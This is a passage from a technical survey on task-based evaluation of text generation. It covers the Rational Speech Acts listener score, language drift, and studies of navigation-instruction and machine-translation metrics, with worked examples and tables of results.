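One system tried to imitate the style of individual writers. It had the second-best BLEU score of the six systems but the worst result with listeners, who found the right object only 68% of the time, and only 46% of the time when the object was furniture.

Human raters predicted task performance much better than the metrics did. Eight graduate students saw each description with its target marked and rated its clarity and fluency. Average clarity ranked the six systems in the same order as identification accuracy, with a correlation of 0.95. This seems to contrast with the doctors who preferred graphs but made better decisions with text. The wording of the clarity question probably explains the difference. Raters had to judge how easily someone who could see the same pictures but didn't know the target would find it, so they were in effect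 predicting the result of the task.

The 2009 results also cast doubt on the human-written references. Listeners took longer with both sets of human descriptions than with those from any of the six systems, and the best system was more accurate (96%) than either human set (91% and 83%). A metric based on similarity to these references therefore favors descriptions like ones that were not especially good for the task. Gatt's lecture slides, *Natural Language Generation and Data-To-Text*, list possible explanations for the mismatch, including that the corpus has many authors with different habits, that some of its descriptions are telegraphic, and that BLEU suits longer texts better. The slides nevertheless conclude that what people write is not necessarily what works.

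Ratings can be much less informative when they aren't tied to a task. *Intrinsic Task-based Evaluation for Referring Expression Generation* responds to a study in which human raters could not distinguish the output of advanced neural models from that of a simple rule-based system or from the original human text. It proposes that raters also identify what each expression refers to and suggest a better one.

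### Scoring a text by what a listener infers

Each of these experiments needed two dozen colleagues as participants. *Communication-based Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Newman, Cohn-Gordon and Potts, 2019) proposes replacing the human listener with a trained model and scoring a text by the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

The idea comes from the Rational Speech Acts model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published in 2012 to explain how people choose and interpret words. It has three parts. A literal listener takes an utterance $u$ at face value and spreads belief over the objects $w$ that it fits:

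$$L_0(w \mid u) \propto t(u, w)\, P(w)$$

Here $t(u,w)$ is 1 if the utterance is true of the object and 0 if it is not, and $P(w)$ is how likely the object was to be the target beforehand. A speaker then prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to the right object:

$$S(u \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(w \mid u) - c(u)]\big)$$

where $c(u)$ is the cost of producing the utterance, such as its length, and $\alpha$ is how strongly the speaker favours the best option. Finally, a pragmatic listener hears the utterance and reasons backwards about which object would have led such a speaker to say it:

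$$L_1(w \mid u) \propto S(u \mid w)\, P(w)$$

Suppose there are three objects, a red chair, a red desk and a blue desk, each equally likely to be the target. The speaker may say one of the words "chair", "red", "desk" and "blue". The costs are zero and $\alpha$ is 1.

The literal listener who hears "red" assigns probability 0.5 to the red chair and 0.5 to the red desk. If the listener hears "chair", the red chair has probability 1. A speaker who means the red chair chooses between the two words in proportion to these probabilities, saying "red" one third of the time and "chair" two thirds of the time. A speaker who means the red desk can say "red" or "desk". Both words give the red desk probability 0.5, so the speaker says each half the time.

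The pragmatic listener hears "red". A speaker would have said "red" with probability 1/3 if they meant the chair, and 1/2 if they meant the red desk. Dividing each probability by their sum gives 0.4 for the chair and 0.6 for the desk. The listener leans towards the desk because a speaker who meant the chair would probably have said "chair".

| Word heard | Literal listener: red chair, red desk, blue desk | Pragmatic listener: red chair, red desk, blue desk |
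|---|---|---|
| "chair" | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| "red" | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| "desk" | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 |
| "blue" | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

With a more careful speaker, the inference is stronger. If $\alpha$ is 4, the pragmatic listener who hears "red" gives the red desk 0.89.

Psychologists use the model to predict what a speaker will say, while Newman and colleagues use the speaker's goal to grade the text a generator produces. If the target is the red desk, "red" and "desk" both score 0.6 with the pragmatic listener, and "blue" scores 0.

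The general form of the score also covers speakers who are unsure. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the speaker's beliefs $S(w)$ and the listener's beliefs after reading the text:

$$M(u) = \sum_w S(w) \log \frac{S(w)}{L(w \mid u)}$$

The divergence between the speaker's beliefs and the listener's is 0 when they match and grows as they move apart. If a forecaster believes that rain is 70% likely and the forecast leads a reader to think it is 50% likely, the divergence is 0.08. If the forecast leads the reader to think it is 95% likely, the divergence is 0.32, so the forecast that makes the reader overconfident scores worse than the one that is too vague. When the speaker knows the target for certain, the formula reduces to $-\log L(w_{\text{target}} \mid u)$. Newman and colleagues convert this into the listener's probability for the target, so that higher is better.

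### The colour test

Newman and colleagues tested the score on a game in which a speaker sees three colour swatches and describes one of them to a listener. They collected descriptions of known quality for 360 sets of swatches.

- 1,912 good descriptions, which they kept only if at least two of three people picked the right colour from them.
- 1,343 ambiguous ones, by workers whom they asked to describe the target truthfully but make it hard to find. "Blue" would do this if the set had a dark blue target and a light blue alternative.
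- 1,909 misleading ones, which were good descriptions of a different colour in the same set.

They trained two neural-network listeners on about 15,000 human descriptions. The literal listener turns a description into a point in colour space with a spread around it, and scores each swatch by how close it is. On new human descriptions, it ranked the right colour first 76.5% of the time, against 33% for guessing. The pragmatic listener uses a speaker network to estimate how likely people are to write a given description for each swatch, then applies Bayes' rule, as in the example. The speaker is learned from human descriptions, whereas the original theory calculates it from a literal listener. The pragmatic listener's accuracy was 75.0%.

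The next table gives the strength of the Spearman correlation between each score and the three quality levels.

| Score | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|
| People playing the listener | 0.70 |
| Literal listener | 0.61 |
| Pragmatic listener | 0.56 |
| METEOR, which also matches synonyms | 0.48 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.44 |
| CIDEr | 0.42 |
| BLEU-1 (the best of the BLEU scores) | 0.35 |

Both listeners beat every overlap metric, though the pragmatic listener's lead over METEOR was modest. BLEU gave middling or high scores to many descriptions regardless of their quality.

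The test somewhat favours the listeners because its quality levels are defined by whether a description leads to the right colour. That is reasonable if communication is the goal, but the experiment can't show that a listener measures quality in any wider sense. The test also compares metrics on single texts, where overlap metrics are weakest.

The literal listener tends to give probabilities near 0 or 1, even for ambiguous descriptions, which should score in the middle. Newman and colleagues attribute this to its training, which rewarded confident answers. The pragmatic listener spreads its scores more evenly but is slightly worse at ranking descriptions.

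Newman and colleagues list further limits of the score. It counts every failure against the speaker, though listeners in their study got about a quarter of good human descriptions wrong. A jumble such as "blue dark on click the" scores as well as the grammatical version if the listener still picks dark blue. And a system that looked up human descriptions would appear perfect without showing any ability to write its own.

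### When the generator and listener agree on a private code

The jumbled sentence illustrates the main objection to using task success as a metric. Developers tend to train generators on good metrics, and if a generator is rewarded whenever its listener succeeds, the reward does nothing to keep its language understandable to anyone else.

Suppose a generator and a listener are trained together on the three pieces of furniture, with success as the only reward and only the words "chair", "red" and "blue". There are six ways to give each object its own word. All six earn a perfect score, but only one matches every word to an object it describes. A generator and listener that start out using English may continue to, but the reward does nothing to ensure it.

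Researchers call this departure from natural language "language drift". *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) studies it with two translation models. The first translates a sentence into a middle language, and the second translates the result into the final language. Both are first trained on human translations. The first model's reward is then the probability that the second gives to the correct final translation, so nothing scores the middle text directly. Under this reward, the middle text drifted away from natural language, "quite dramatically so".

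Drift takes different forms, and one measure does not catch them all. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) calls the loss of grammar and fluency structural drift, and measures it as the probability of the message under a language model that took no part in the game. Fine-tuning a captioning model on reward alone produced no grammatical sentences. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model's word probabilities (a KL term, the same divergence as in the listener score) restored fluency. However, one of the resulting captions has Mike, a cartoon boy, "sitting on the tent", which is good English but wrong about the picture, so a fluency score would not detect the error.

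Reward training of chatbots often includes a similar penalty with the same limit. It keeps the text close to what the original model would have written but does not ensure that the text is true.

The remedies differ in what they hold fixed. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* adds language-model likelihood to the reward to protect grammar, and ties the intermediate text to a picture to protect meaning. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* proposes leaving the language model unchanged, sampling several captions from it, and using the listener only to choose among them. Every output is then a caption the original model could have produced. This method resembles the speaker in the Rational Speech Acts model, who picks from a fixed vocabulary with fixed meanings.

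Other methods try to keep the generator's output close to human text. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) combines two of them. One mixes ordinary training on human sentences into the reward training, but can collapse late in the process. The other repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the generator on the task, then trains the original to imitate the copy's output. This slows the drift away from human text but leaves the generator worse at predicting it.

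*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021) uses multiple tasks to limit drift in word meanings. A pair of agents that uses "chair" in only one game can change its meaning without doing worse. If they use the word in many tasks, a new meaning has to work in all of them, and the original meaning usually already does.

Drift is mostly a risk during training, so it is safer to use an interpreter only to test finished texts. The interpreter in the bird study, for example, was trained on human captions, separately from the generators. But a developer who tries hundreds of generators and keeps the one with the best score is also optimising for that interpreter, only more slowly. Using two copies of one language model as generator and interpreter poses a related risk because they may share associations that a human reader lacks.

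Resemblance to a reference is useful here as a warning. If task success rises while overlap with human text falls sharply, the generator has either found a better way to describe things or started using a private code. Testing the same text on an interpreter that had no part in the training, preferably a person, can show which. In the furniture game, a newcomer who knows English would do well with one of the six pairings and badly with the other five.

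## Route instructions for people and navigation agents

A route description has more ways to fail than a description of one object. A mistake in an early step can put the reader in the wrong corridor, where none of the later steps make sense. The task still has a clear result, since the reader either reaches the goal or doesn't.

An early study got good results on both intrinsic and task measures. In *Navigational Instruction Generation as Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Neural Machine Translation*, Daniele, Bansal and Walter (2016) generated directions for simple virtual corridors with patterned floors and a few pieces of furniture. The BLEU score against human directions was 72 averaged over single sentences and 45 over the whole test set. In 441 attempts, 42 people reached the goal slightly more often with the generated directions than with human ones. But agreement on a single system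 can't show whether BLEU would rank several systems correctly.

### Seven kinds of directions for the same routes

Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, compared several sources of directions. They used Room-to-Room, a dataset of routes through real buildings that people can explore on a screen by moving between 360-degree photographs. In 11,886 attempts, 37 people read an instruction and tried to reach the goal, with three people attempting each instruction. An attempt on this dataset usually counts as a success if the person stops within three metres of the goal.

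Two of the sources were neural generators that write directions from the photographs, Speaker-Follower (2018) and EnvDrop (2019). Developers had used both widely to write extra training text for navigation agents, which are programs that follow written directions through a simulated building. Zhao and colleagues also built a template system, Crafty, which fills in stock phrases and has the advantage of reading object labels from the dataset. They had people write new instructions for the same routes, and then damaged those instructions in three ways:

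- they replaced direction words at random with others from the same group, such as "left" with "right" or "inside" with "outside";
- they exchanged the objects and rooms in the text, so that the reader leaves the bathroom to enter the bedroom when it should be the other way round;
- they deleted, repeated or reordered whole phrases.

The table covers the 340 routes on which they tested all seven kinds of text. CIDEr is multiplied by 100.

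| Instructions | Words | Reached the goal (%) | Followers' rating (1–5) | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 54 | 75.1 | 4.25 | 9.9 | 6.7 | 21.0 |
| Human, phrases changed | 52 | 62.6 | 3.85 | 9.8 | 7.4 | 20.1 |
| Human, directions swapped | 55 | 58.9 | 3.67 | 8.2 | 5.7 | 19.4 |
| Human, objects swapped | 55 | 51.3 | 3.33 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 17.8 |
| EnvDrop | 22 | 47.7 | 3.83 | 24.5 | 49.3 | 20.2 |
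| Crafty | 71 | 43.6 | 3.48 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 12.0 |
| Speaker-Follower | 25 | 42.3 | 3.64 | 23.3 | 40.1 | 18.7 |

People did worse with instructions from either neural generator than with deliberately damaged human instructions. With about 1,000 attempts per row, the 11-point gap between EnvDrop and the direction-swapped instructions is too large to be due to chance. Crafty and Speaker-Follower performed about equally well. These routes run through buildings the generators had seen in training. In new buildings, success fell to 42.3% for EnvDrop and 35.8% for Speaker-Follower.

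More than half of the followers arrived even with swapped directions, presumably because they could tell from the landmarks when they had gone the wrong way. Wrong landmarks did more harm than wrong directions. Time was a useless measure here. People took about 42 seconds with the neural generators' directions and 54 with the human-written ones, because short texts take less time to read and some followers may have given up.

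### What a wrong turn costs in BLEU

BLEU and CIDEr gave the two neural generators much higher scores than the human writers. The reference texts come from Room-to-Room, which the neural generators were also trained on, so they share its brief style. The people who wrote the new instructions used about twice as many words and their own phrasing. This error is systematic, so averaging over more texts cannot remove it.

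Swapping a direction changes BLEU little by comparison. Suppose a 54-word instruction matches its reference exactly, and someone changes one "left" in the middle to "right". The instruction loses one matching word, two matching two-word sequences, three matching three-word sequences and four matching four-word sequences. The four precisions become 53/54, 51/53, 49/52 and 47/51, and BLEU falls from 1 to 0.95. Real instructions lose less per swap because they share few long sequences with the references. The wrong word may even count as a match, since most routes include turns in both directions and "right" probably occurs somewhere in the reference.

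In the trial, Zhao and colleagues swapped several words per instruction. Average BLEU fell by 1.7 points, METEOR by 1.2 and ROUGE by 1.9, while success fell by 16.2 percentage points. EnvDrop scored 14.6 BLEU points higher than the unaltered human text, so a difference in style changed BLEU more than eight times as much as errors in the directions did.

### Followers' ratings

After each attempt, the follower rated the instruction from 1 (far too many mistakes to follow) to 5 (no mistakes and very easy). These ratings also misranked the texts. EnvDrop got 3.83 and the direction-swapped instructions 3.67, although far fewer people reached the goal with EnvDrop. The object-swapped instructions got the lowest rating of all seven but had higher success rates than EnvDrop, Crafty and Speaker-Follower. Across the seven kinds of text, the Spearman correlation between rating and success, calculated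 from the published averages, is 0.68, far better than BLEU's −0.07 and about the same as SPICE's 0.64.

A likely reason is that the question is about mistakes, and followers only know about the mistakes they notice. A follower who reads that a bathroom is ahead but sees a bedroom will mark the instruction down, even after working out the route, while one who follows a vague 22-word instruction and confidently stops in the wrong room may think the text was fine. In the 2009 competition on referring expressions, clarity ratings predicted success almost perfectly, but those raters could see the target.

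### Which automatic scores predicted success

Zhao and colleagues then computed Kendall correlations between each automatic score and the results of the human attempts, both for whole systems, using average scores, and for single instructions. There were nine "systems", because each neural generator counted twice, once in familiar buildings and once in new ones.

They used two measures of human success. One is the plain success rate. The other, SPL, gives less credit for a roundabout path:

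$$\text{SPL} = \text{success} \times \frac{\text{shortest distance}}{\max(\text{shortest distance},\ \text{distance walked})}$$

A person who walks 20 metres to a goal 10 metres away scores 0.5, and a person who doesn't reach it scores 0. The table gives 90% intervals for the correlations.

| Automatic score | Systems, success | Systems, SPL | Single instructions, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | −0.22 to 0.39 | −0.22 to 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.00 |
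| CIDEr | −0.22 to 0.39 | −0.22 to 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.00 |
| METEOR | −0.39 to 0.28 | −0.39 to −0.06 | −0.05 to −0.02 |
| ROUGE | −0.28 to 0.39 | −0.33 to 0.00 | −0.05 to −0.01 |
| SPICE | −0.06 to 0.61 | 0.44 to 0.78 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| BERTScore | −0.22 to 0.39 | −0.22 to 0.00 | 0.07 to 0.12 |
| Three navigation agents | −0.33 to 0.39 | 0.00 to 0.33 | 0.20 to 0.24 |
| Compatibility model | −0.17 to 0.50 | 0.00 to 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.17 |

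The correlations for the four word-overlap metrics are near zero or slightly negative throughout. Style can't fully explain this, because the metrics also showed no correlation when Zhao and colleagues looked only at single instructions from the two neural generators, whose styles are similar. Success with those instructions often depends on one word, and overlap metrics give that word no special weight.

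SPICE, which compares the objects and relations in two texts, was the only metric with a clear system-level correlation. The evidence for this correlation is good for SPL but weaker for plain success, where the interval just includes zero. The published averages for the nine systems give a correlation of 0.53. SPICE does not depend on sentence patterns, so the new human writers' own phrasing lowered their scores only a little, and wrong objects lowered scores more than any other damage did. Crafty also came last on SPICE by a wide margin, though people did as well with Crafty as with Speaker-Follower. SPICE was almost useless for single instructions, because each mentions only a few objects and relations, which makes its score very noisy.

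The navigation agents had the opposite pattern. Zhao and colleagues trained three copies of one agent from different random starting points and scored each instruction by their average SPL. Because the agents try to follow the instruction, a wrong turn can affect the score. They predicted human success on single instructions best, but the correlation was still low, at 0.22. Ignoring ties, the agents put about 61 of every 100 pairs of instructions in the right order. Part of the shortfall is noise in the human results, since only three people tried each instruction.

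When whole systems were compared, the agents' intervals were wide and mostly close to zero. The agents had been trained on Room-to-Room instructions, and several of the systems produced very different ones. Crafty's phrases, such as "pivot right, so it is in back of you", are odd, but a person can follow them. An agent not trained on such wording may fail for that reason alone, as the bird classifier seemed to.

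### The compatibility model

The last score in the table comes from a model that Zhao and colleagues built to judge an instruction without reference texts and without anyone following it. One network converts the instruction into a vector. Another processes the route's photographs in order, together with the directions of travel, and outputs a second vector. The score $S$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

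Training requires matching and mismatched pairs of instructions and routes. The matching pairs came from about 14,000 human instructions in Room-to-Room. To get more, Zhao and colleagues machine-translated the instructions into ten other languages and back, and kept only paraphrases whose BLEU against the original was between 0.25 and 0.70, which removes garbled versions and near-copies. This made 110,601 matching pairs. For the mismatched pairs, they damaged instructions in the three ways described above or changed the route. They changed routes by reversing them, by replacing all but the first or last two stops with a random walk, or by swapping one stop for a neighbouring one.

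The training loss has two parts. The first compares each correct pair with all the other combinations in a batch:

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{S_{ii}/t}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ij}/t}}$$

$S_{ij}$ is the score for instruction $i$ with route $j$, and $t$ is a number learned in training that controls how strongly score differences affect the fraction. Suppose $t$ is 0.5 and an instruction scores 0.8 with its own route and 0.3 and 0.1 with two others. The fraction is 0.62 and the loss is 0.48. If the scores for both wrong routes fall to −0.2, the loss drops to 0.24. The same calculation is then done for each route against all the instructions.

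The second part classifies each pair as matching or not, and only this part uses the damaged pairs directly as examples of a mismatch. It converts $S$ into a probability and multiplies the usual penalty by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the right answer. A pair with $p = 0.9$ adds about 0.001 to the loss and a pair with $p = 0.5$ adds 0.17, so training concentrates on the difficult pairs.

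Zhao and colleagues tested how often the model scores a good instruction above a bad one. They counted a generated instruction as good if at least two of its three followers reached the destination, and counted all the original Room-to-Room instructions as good. The model ranked the good instruction higher 73.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 52.3% for an earlier model of this kind. Adding the batch comparison to the loss raised this rate by 9 to 10 points. On artificially damaged instructions, the rate was 82% to 94%, depending on the type of damage.

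This difference points to a weak assumption that errors made by hand resemble those generators make. The method also assumes that a damaged instruction is a bad one, though 58.9% of followers still reached the destination when directions were swapped. The model learned only the Room-to-Room style, which probably explains why it couldn't rank dissimilar systems. Zhao and colleagues avoided training it on output from the generators under test, so it did not simply learn to recognise them.

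For single instructions, the compatibility model did about as well as three agents on neural generators' text, and it agreed better with followers' ratings. Zhao and colleagues also used it to score 170,000 Speaker-Follower instructions and trained navigation agents on the best-scoring ones. These agents consistently did better than agents trained on random samples of the same size. Zhao and colleagues recommend SPICE for choosing between systems when references exist, and the compatibility model otherwise. They also suggest using the model as a training reward, though a generator trained on it could learn to exploit its errors, as happens when a generator and listener develop a private code.

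### An agent that missed the gap

*Less is More* (Wang, Montgomery and colleagues, 2021) describes a second trial by an overlapping team at Google, with about 20,000 attempts by 70 people. It tested Marky-mT5, a generator that first picks out landmarks in the photographs and then writes directions that mention them. On Room-to-Room routes in new buildings, people reached the goal 70.8% of the time with Marky-mT5's instructions, 74.9% with human ones, 42.0% with Speaker-Follower's and 41.7% with EnvDrop's. Speaker-Follower scored 35.8% on the same set of routes in the first trial, so a different group of followers can apparently shift a result by several points, and success rates are safest to compare within one trial.

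The followers' ratings ranged only from 4.0 for EnvDrop to 4.5 for the human instructions, though the success rates differed by 33 points.

Wang and colleagues also tested instructions on Room-across-Room, a dataset with longer routes and more detailed instructions. They compared three versions of their system. The first saw only the view towards the next stop, the second also used landmarks chosen by a trained detector, and the third got landmarks extracted from the human instructions. Success rates are percentages. The agent's results, BLEU and CIDEr cover English, Hindi and Telugu instructions combined, while SPICE covers English only.

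| Instructions | People's success | Agent's success | BLEU | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View towards the next stop only | 53.3 | 53.6 | 6.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Detector's landmarks | 61.5 | 55.7 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Landmarks from human instructions | 63.3 | 56.4 | 13.4 | 31.7 | 16.2 |
| Human | 78.4 | 56.5 | | | |

The agent ranks all four sets of instructions in the same order as people do, but its success rates differ by only 3 points, while people's differ by 25. People did 17 points worse with the detector's version than with human writing, a gap that testing with the agent alone would mostly miss. An agent that gets lost in more than four out of ten attempts with good human instructions probably benefits little from better ones, so its success rates barely differ between good texts.

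BLEU and CIDEr scores fell by more than half when the detector chose the landmarks, but people's success in following the instructions fell by less than 2 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to the choice of landmarks. If the reference mentions a sofa and the generator mentions the lamp beside it, the text overlaps less with the reference, but the reader still finds the way. Wang and colleagues advise using automatic scores only to compare similar models.

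SPICE ranks the three versions of Marky-mT5 in the right order but fails on a comparison with an older design, Speaker-Follower. Speaker-Follower, retrained on Room-across-Room, has a higher SPICE score than the version of Marky-mT5 without landmarks (13.0 against 10.0), but people did better on Room-to-Room routes with that version of Marky-mT5 (64.9% against 57.8%). This weakens the case for using SPICE to rank systems of very different designs.

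### How papers from 2025 and 2026 evaluate instructions

Much of the recent work on generating instructions is meant to produce training data for agents, and is evaluated accordingly. Cui, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Vision-Language Navigation Instructions Incorporated Fine-Grained Alignment Annotations*, generated 534,810 instructions. They report BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr, and measure how much four navigation agents improve after training on the instructions. Agent improvement is a sound test of training data, but it can't establish whether a person could follow the directions. Instructions from Speaker-Follower and EnvDrop were useful for training agents even though people following them got lost more than half the time.

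He, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid both references and agents in *NavComposer*, arguing that an agent's score mixes the quality of the text with other factors. Their evaluation system uses a trained matcher much like the compatibility model, a language model that grades how well the text fits the actions, scenes and objects along the route, and measures of variety. The grading seems to favour their own generator. The lists of actions, scenes and objects come from its modules, and when a rival generator has no such lists, He and colleagues grade its text against those of their own best version. Their generator averaged 5.1 out of 10, and the best of the other systems averaged 3.0. One variant that wrote little besides turns and movements scored highest for actions and worst for matching the route, so the separate scores can at least reveal this kind of text.

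Human evaluators now often rate instructions. In *Language-Conditioned World Modeling for Visual Navigation* (2026), they watch a video of the route, look at a map of it and rate the instruction from 1 to 6 on five qualities. The average rating over 640 samples was 5.2. Such raters can catch a wrong turn or an invented object, but they are less likely to notice that "go through the door" is ambiguous in a room with three doors, because the video has already shown them which one to take.

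The generator in *GoViG* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) receives only views of the start and the goal, predicts the views in between, and writes directions from them, either in one pass or by alternating between predicting and writing. Two navigation agents followed the instructions, and 21 participants rated how well instructions for 320 routes matched the path, on a scale from 1 to 6. The table gives the results for one agent; the order of the sources was almost the same with the other.

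| Instructions | BLEU-4 | Agent's success (%) | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | | 36 | |
| GoViG, alternating | 0.32 | 34 | 4.85 |
| GoViG, one pass | 0.29 | 31 | 4.52 |
| C-Instructor | 0.22 | 29 | 3.08 |
| Gemini 3.0 | 0.09 | 27 | 3.54 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 0.09 | 26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning | 0.09 | 25 | 3.76 |
| LANA | 0.05 | 18 | 2.67 |

All three measures put GoViG first and LANA last. They rank C-Instructor, an earlier generator that Wu and colleagues retrained on their data, differently. Among GoViG's rivals, it did best with the agents and on BLEU, but raters preferred all three general-purpose models, which were given only a prompt. The agents may have done well with C-Instructor because it writes in the style they know. Or the raters may have undervalued it because they were not navigating themselves. Having a few people follow the instructions from C-Instructor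 and GPT-4o would test these explanations.

The agent reached the goal only 36% of the time with human instructions. A generator that comes within two points of that has matched human writing for this agent. Given the results for Marky-mT5, this is weak evidence that it has matched human writing for people.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VTInstructor*, make the widest comparison of overlap metrics with an agent's success. They had twelve general-purpose models write directions for the same routes, with sample instructions in the prompt to show the expected style, and gave the directions to an agent called CorrectNav. They conclude that text metrics correlate positively with navigation success, but the strength of the correlation depends on the metric. Across the twelve models, the Spearman correlations with the agent's success, calculated from the published figures, are 0.92 for SPICE,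 0.87 for METEOR, 0.44 for BLEU-4 and 0.22 for CIDEr. Grok 4 ranks eleventh by CIDEr and third by the agent's success, and GLM-4.6V has the reverse ranks. SPICE's good result agrees with Zhao and colleagues' recommendation, and the shared style samples probably helped.

With directions from Claude Opus 4.6, the agent stopped near the goal 21.7% of the time, the lowest figure for any model. But it passed within three metres of the goal in 48.8% of attempts, more often than with Qwen3.5-9B, whose success rate was 36.2%. Much of the trouble was therefore in knowing where to stop. A person might or might not do better with the same final directions, and the agent's score alone can't show whether those directions were poor or the agent followed them poorly.

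VTInstructor reached 63.3% with the agent, against 61.6% for human instructions. Yang and colleagues caution that one agent cannot show that their text is better than human writing. They trained the system partly with a reward made up entirely of overlap metrics, with BLEU-1, BLEU-4 and METEOR weighted at 0.25 each, ROUGE-L at 0.20 and CIDEr at 0.05. This reward raised BLEU-4 from 0.308 to 0.320, but they report the agent's success only for the finished system, so it isn't clear how much the reward helped anyone follow the directions. They suggest that success or failure signals from an agent could be added. Three annotators also rated directions for 50 room-tour videos on how easily a stranger could reproduce the route, and gave VTInstructor 4.35 out of 5 and GPT-5.4 2.29.

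Another weakness of agents as judges is that they may fail because they do not recognise a stucco wall in a grainy photograph, even when the text is clear. Shami, Dey and colleagues (2026) address this in *GROKE* by using a language model that follows outdoor directions on OpenStreetMap data, with streets and landmarks supplied as text. The model splits each instruction into steps and chooses the next point on the map until it has finished. It reached the goal for 66.4% of 700 instructions, while people using street photographs had reached it 86% of the time.

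To check the judge, Shami and colleagues asked people whether each of 100 instructions was navigable and compared the answers with the model's performance. The answers had a weak but statistically significant correlation with the model's success (0.29) and with its final distance from the goal (−0.31). The first correlation is between two yes-or-no measures, which limits how high it can go. If people judged 86% of the instructions navigable and the model succeeded on 74%, as reported, the maximum is 0.68. The judge also can't test directions that depend on what a place looks like, such as turning at the house with the red door, because the map doesn't record the colour of doors.

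## Translations passed on to another program

Machine translation often has no human reader. For example, a company whose booking assistant only understands English can translate each customer's message before passing it to the assistant. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who asks in Chinese whether there is any good Jamaican food in Cambridge. The question is mistranslated as whether Cambridge has a good meal in Jamaica, and the assistant looks for restaurants in Jamaica. If a low metric score reliably meant that the assistant was about to fail, the assistant could ask the customer to rephrase. The paper tests whether nine metrics are good enough for this.

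### Which failures are the translation's fault

They used three tasks, each with an interpreter that understands only one language.

- In semantic parsing, the interpreter turns a question about flights into a database query. It succeeds if the query returns the right results.
- In question answering, it finds the answer to a question in a paragraph, and only an exact match counts.
- In dialogue state tracking, it keeps a list of what a customer wants, such as where a taxi should pick them up and when it should arrive. Every item on the list has to be right.

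Each test sentence exists in the interpreter's language and in professional translations into other languages, covering nearly 40 language pairs. Moghe and colleagues first ran the interpreter on the original sentences and kept only those it handled correctly. They then machine-translated the foreign versions into the interpreter's language and ran the interpreter on the results. They call a failure on a machine-translated sentence a breakdown and attribute it to the translation, because the interpreter had handled the original sentence correctly.

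Breakdowns affected 17% of the question answering examples translated from Spanish and 47% of those from Turkish. In dialogue state tracking, the rate ranged from 34% for German to 55% for Chinese.

### From a score to a prediction

A metric outputs a number, so predicting a breakdown requires a cutoff. For each metric, task and language pair, Moghe and colleagues divided the range of scores into ten intervals and picked the cutoff that worked best on a development set. A translation scoring below the cutoff counts as a predicted breakdown.

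They compared the predictions with the real outcomes using Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which suits cases where one outcome is much more common than the other. If $a$ is the number of accepted translations that worked, $b$ accepted ones that broke the task, $c$ rejected ones that would have worked and $d$ rejected ones that broke it, then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

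The MCC is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for random guessing. Suppose 70 of 100 translations work and 30 break the task, and a metric accepts 50 of the 70 and 15 of the 30. Then $a = 50$, $b = 15$, $c = 20$ and $d = 15$, and the MCC is 450/2,186, or 0.21. The metric is right about 65 of the 100 translations, while accepting all of them would be right about 70. Its rejections are still somewhat informative, since 15 of the 35 rejected translations break the task, compared with 15 of the 65 accepted ones.

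The table gives the average MCC over language pairs. chrF is similar to BLEU but counts shared sequences of characters. COMET-DA was trained only on human ratings, and COMET-MQM was also trained on errors that professional translators had marked.

| Metric | Semantic parsing | Question answering | Dialogue state tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.179 | 0.121 | 0.082 |
| chrF | 0.234 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
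| BERTScore | 0.205 | 0.127 | 0.071 |
| COMET-DA | 0.228 | 0.137 | 0.244 |
| COMET-MQM | 0.132 | 0.027 | 0.204 |
| Random guessing | −0.034 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

Every average in the table is below 0.3, which Moghe and colleagues count as negligible. A majority vote of the three best metrics for each task reached only 0.251, 0.168 and 0.248, which suggests that the metrics tend to make the same mistakes. For dialogue, COMET-DA was clearly better than the overlap metrics. For parsing, chrF did slightly better than COMET-DA, although learned metrics usually agree much better with human ratings.

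The scores behind these averages vary widely. With an English parser, COMET-DA's MCC was −0.122 for sentences translated from German and 0.279 for those from Spanish. The low figures for question answering may partly come from the setup. Moghe and colleagues scored the question and the whole paragraph, and predicted a breakdown if either fell below the cutoff, so a bad sentence far from the answer could cause a false alarm.

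The metrics also had the advantage of using the original English sentence as the reference, which wouldn't be available in a real assistant. Without it, a developer could translate the output back into the customer's language and compare it with what the customer wrote. When Moghe and colleagues did this, COMET-DA's MCC fell from 0.228 to 0.071 for parsing and from 0.244 to 0.083 for dialogue.

### Small errors that break the task

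A customer asks for a flight from Cincinnati to New York City next Saturday on United Airlines. The translation leaves out the airline but is otherwise correct. COMET-DA gives it 0.51, far above the cutoff of −0.028 for that language pair, but the database query would return flights on every airline. Other mistranslations also passed the COMET-DA cutoff. One changed San Diego to Santiago, and the parser dropped the destination from its query. Another changed a taxi due at 14:30 to one due at 2:30, which the dialogue tracker recorded as 2:30 a.m. A third changed "Leicester" to "Lester".

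Metrics also reject translations that work. COMET-DA gave a correct translation about flying from Miami to Cleveland on Sunday afternoon a score of −0.1, below the cutoff. It also rejected "Yeah, make a reservation for three people" where the reference was "yes. book for 3 people."

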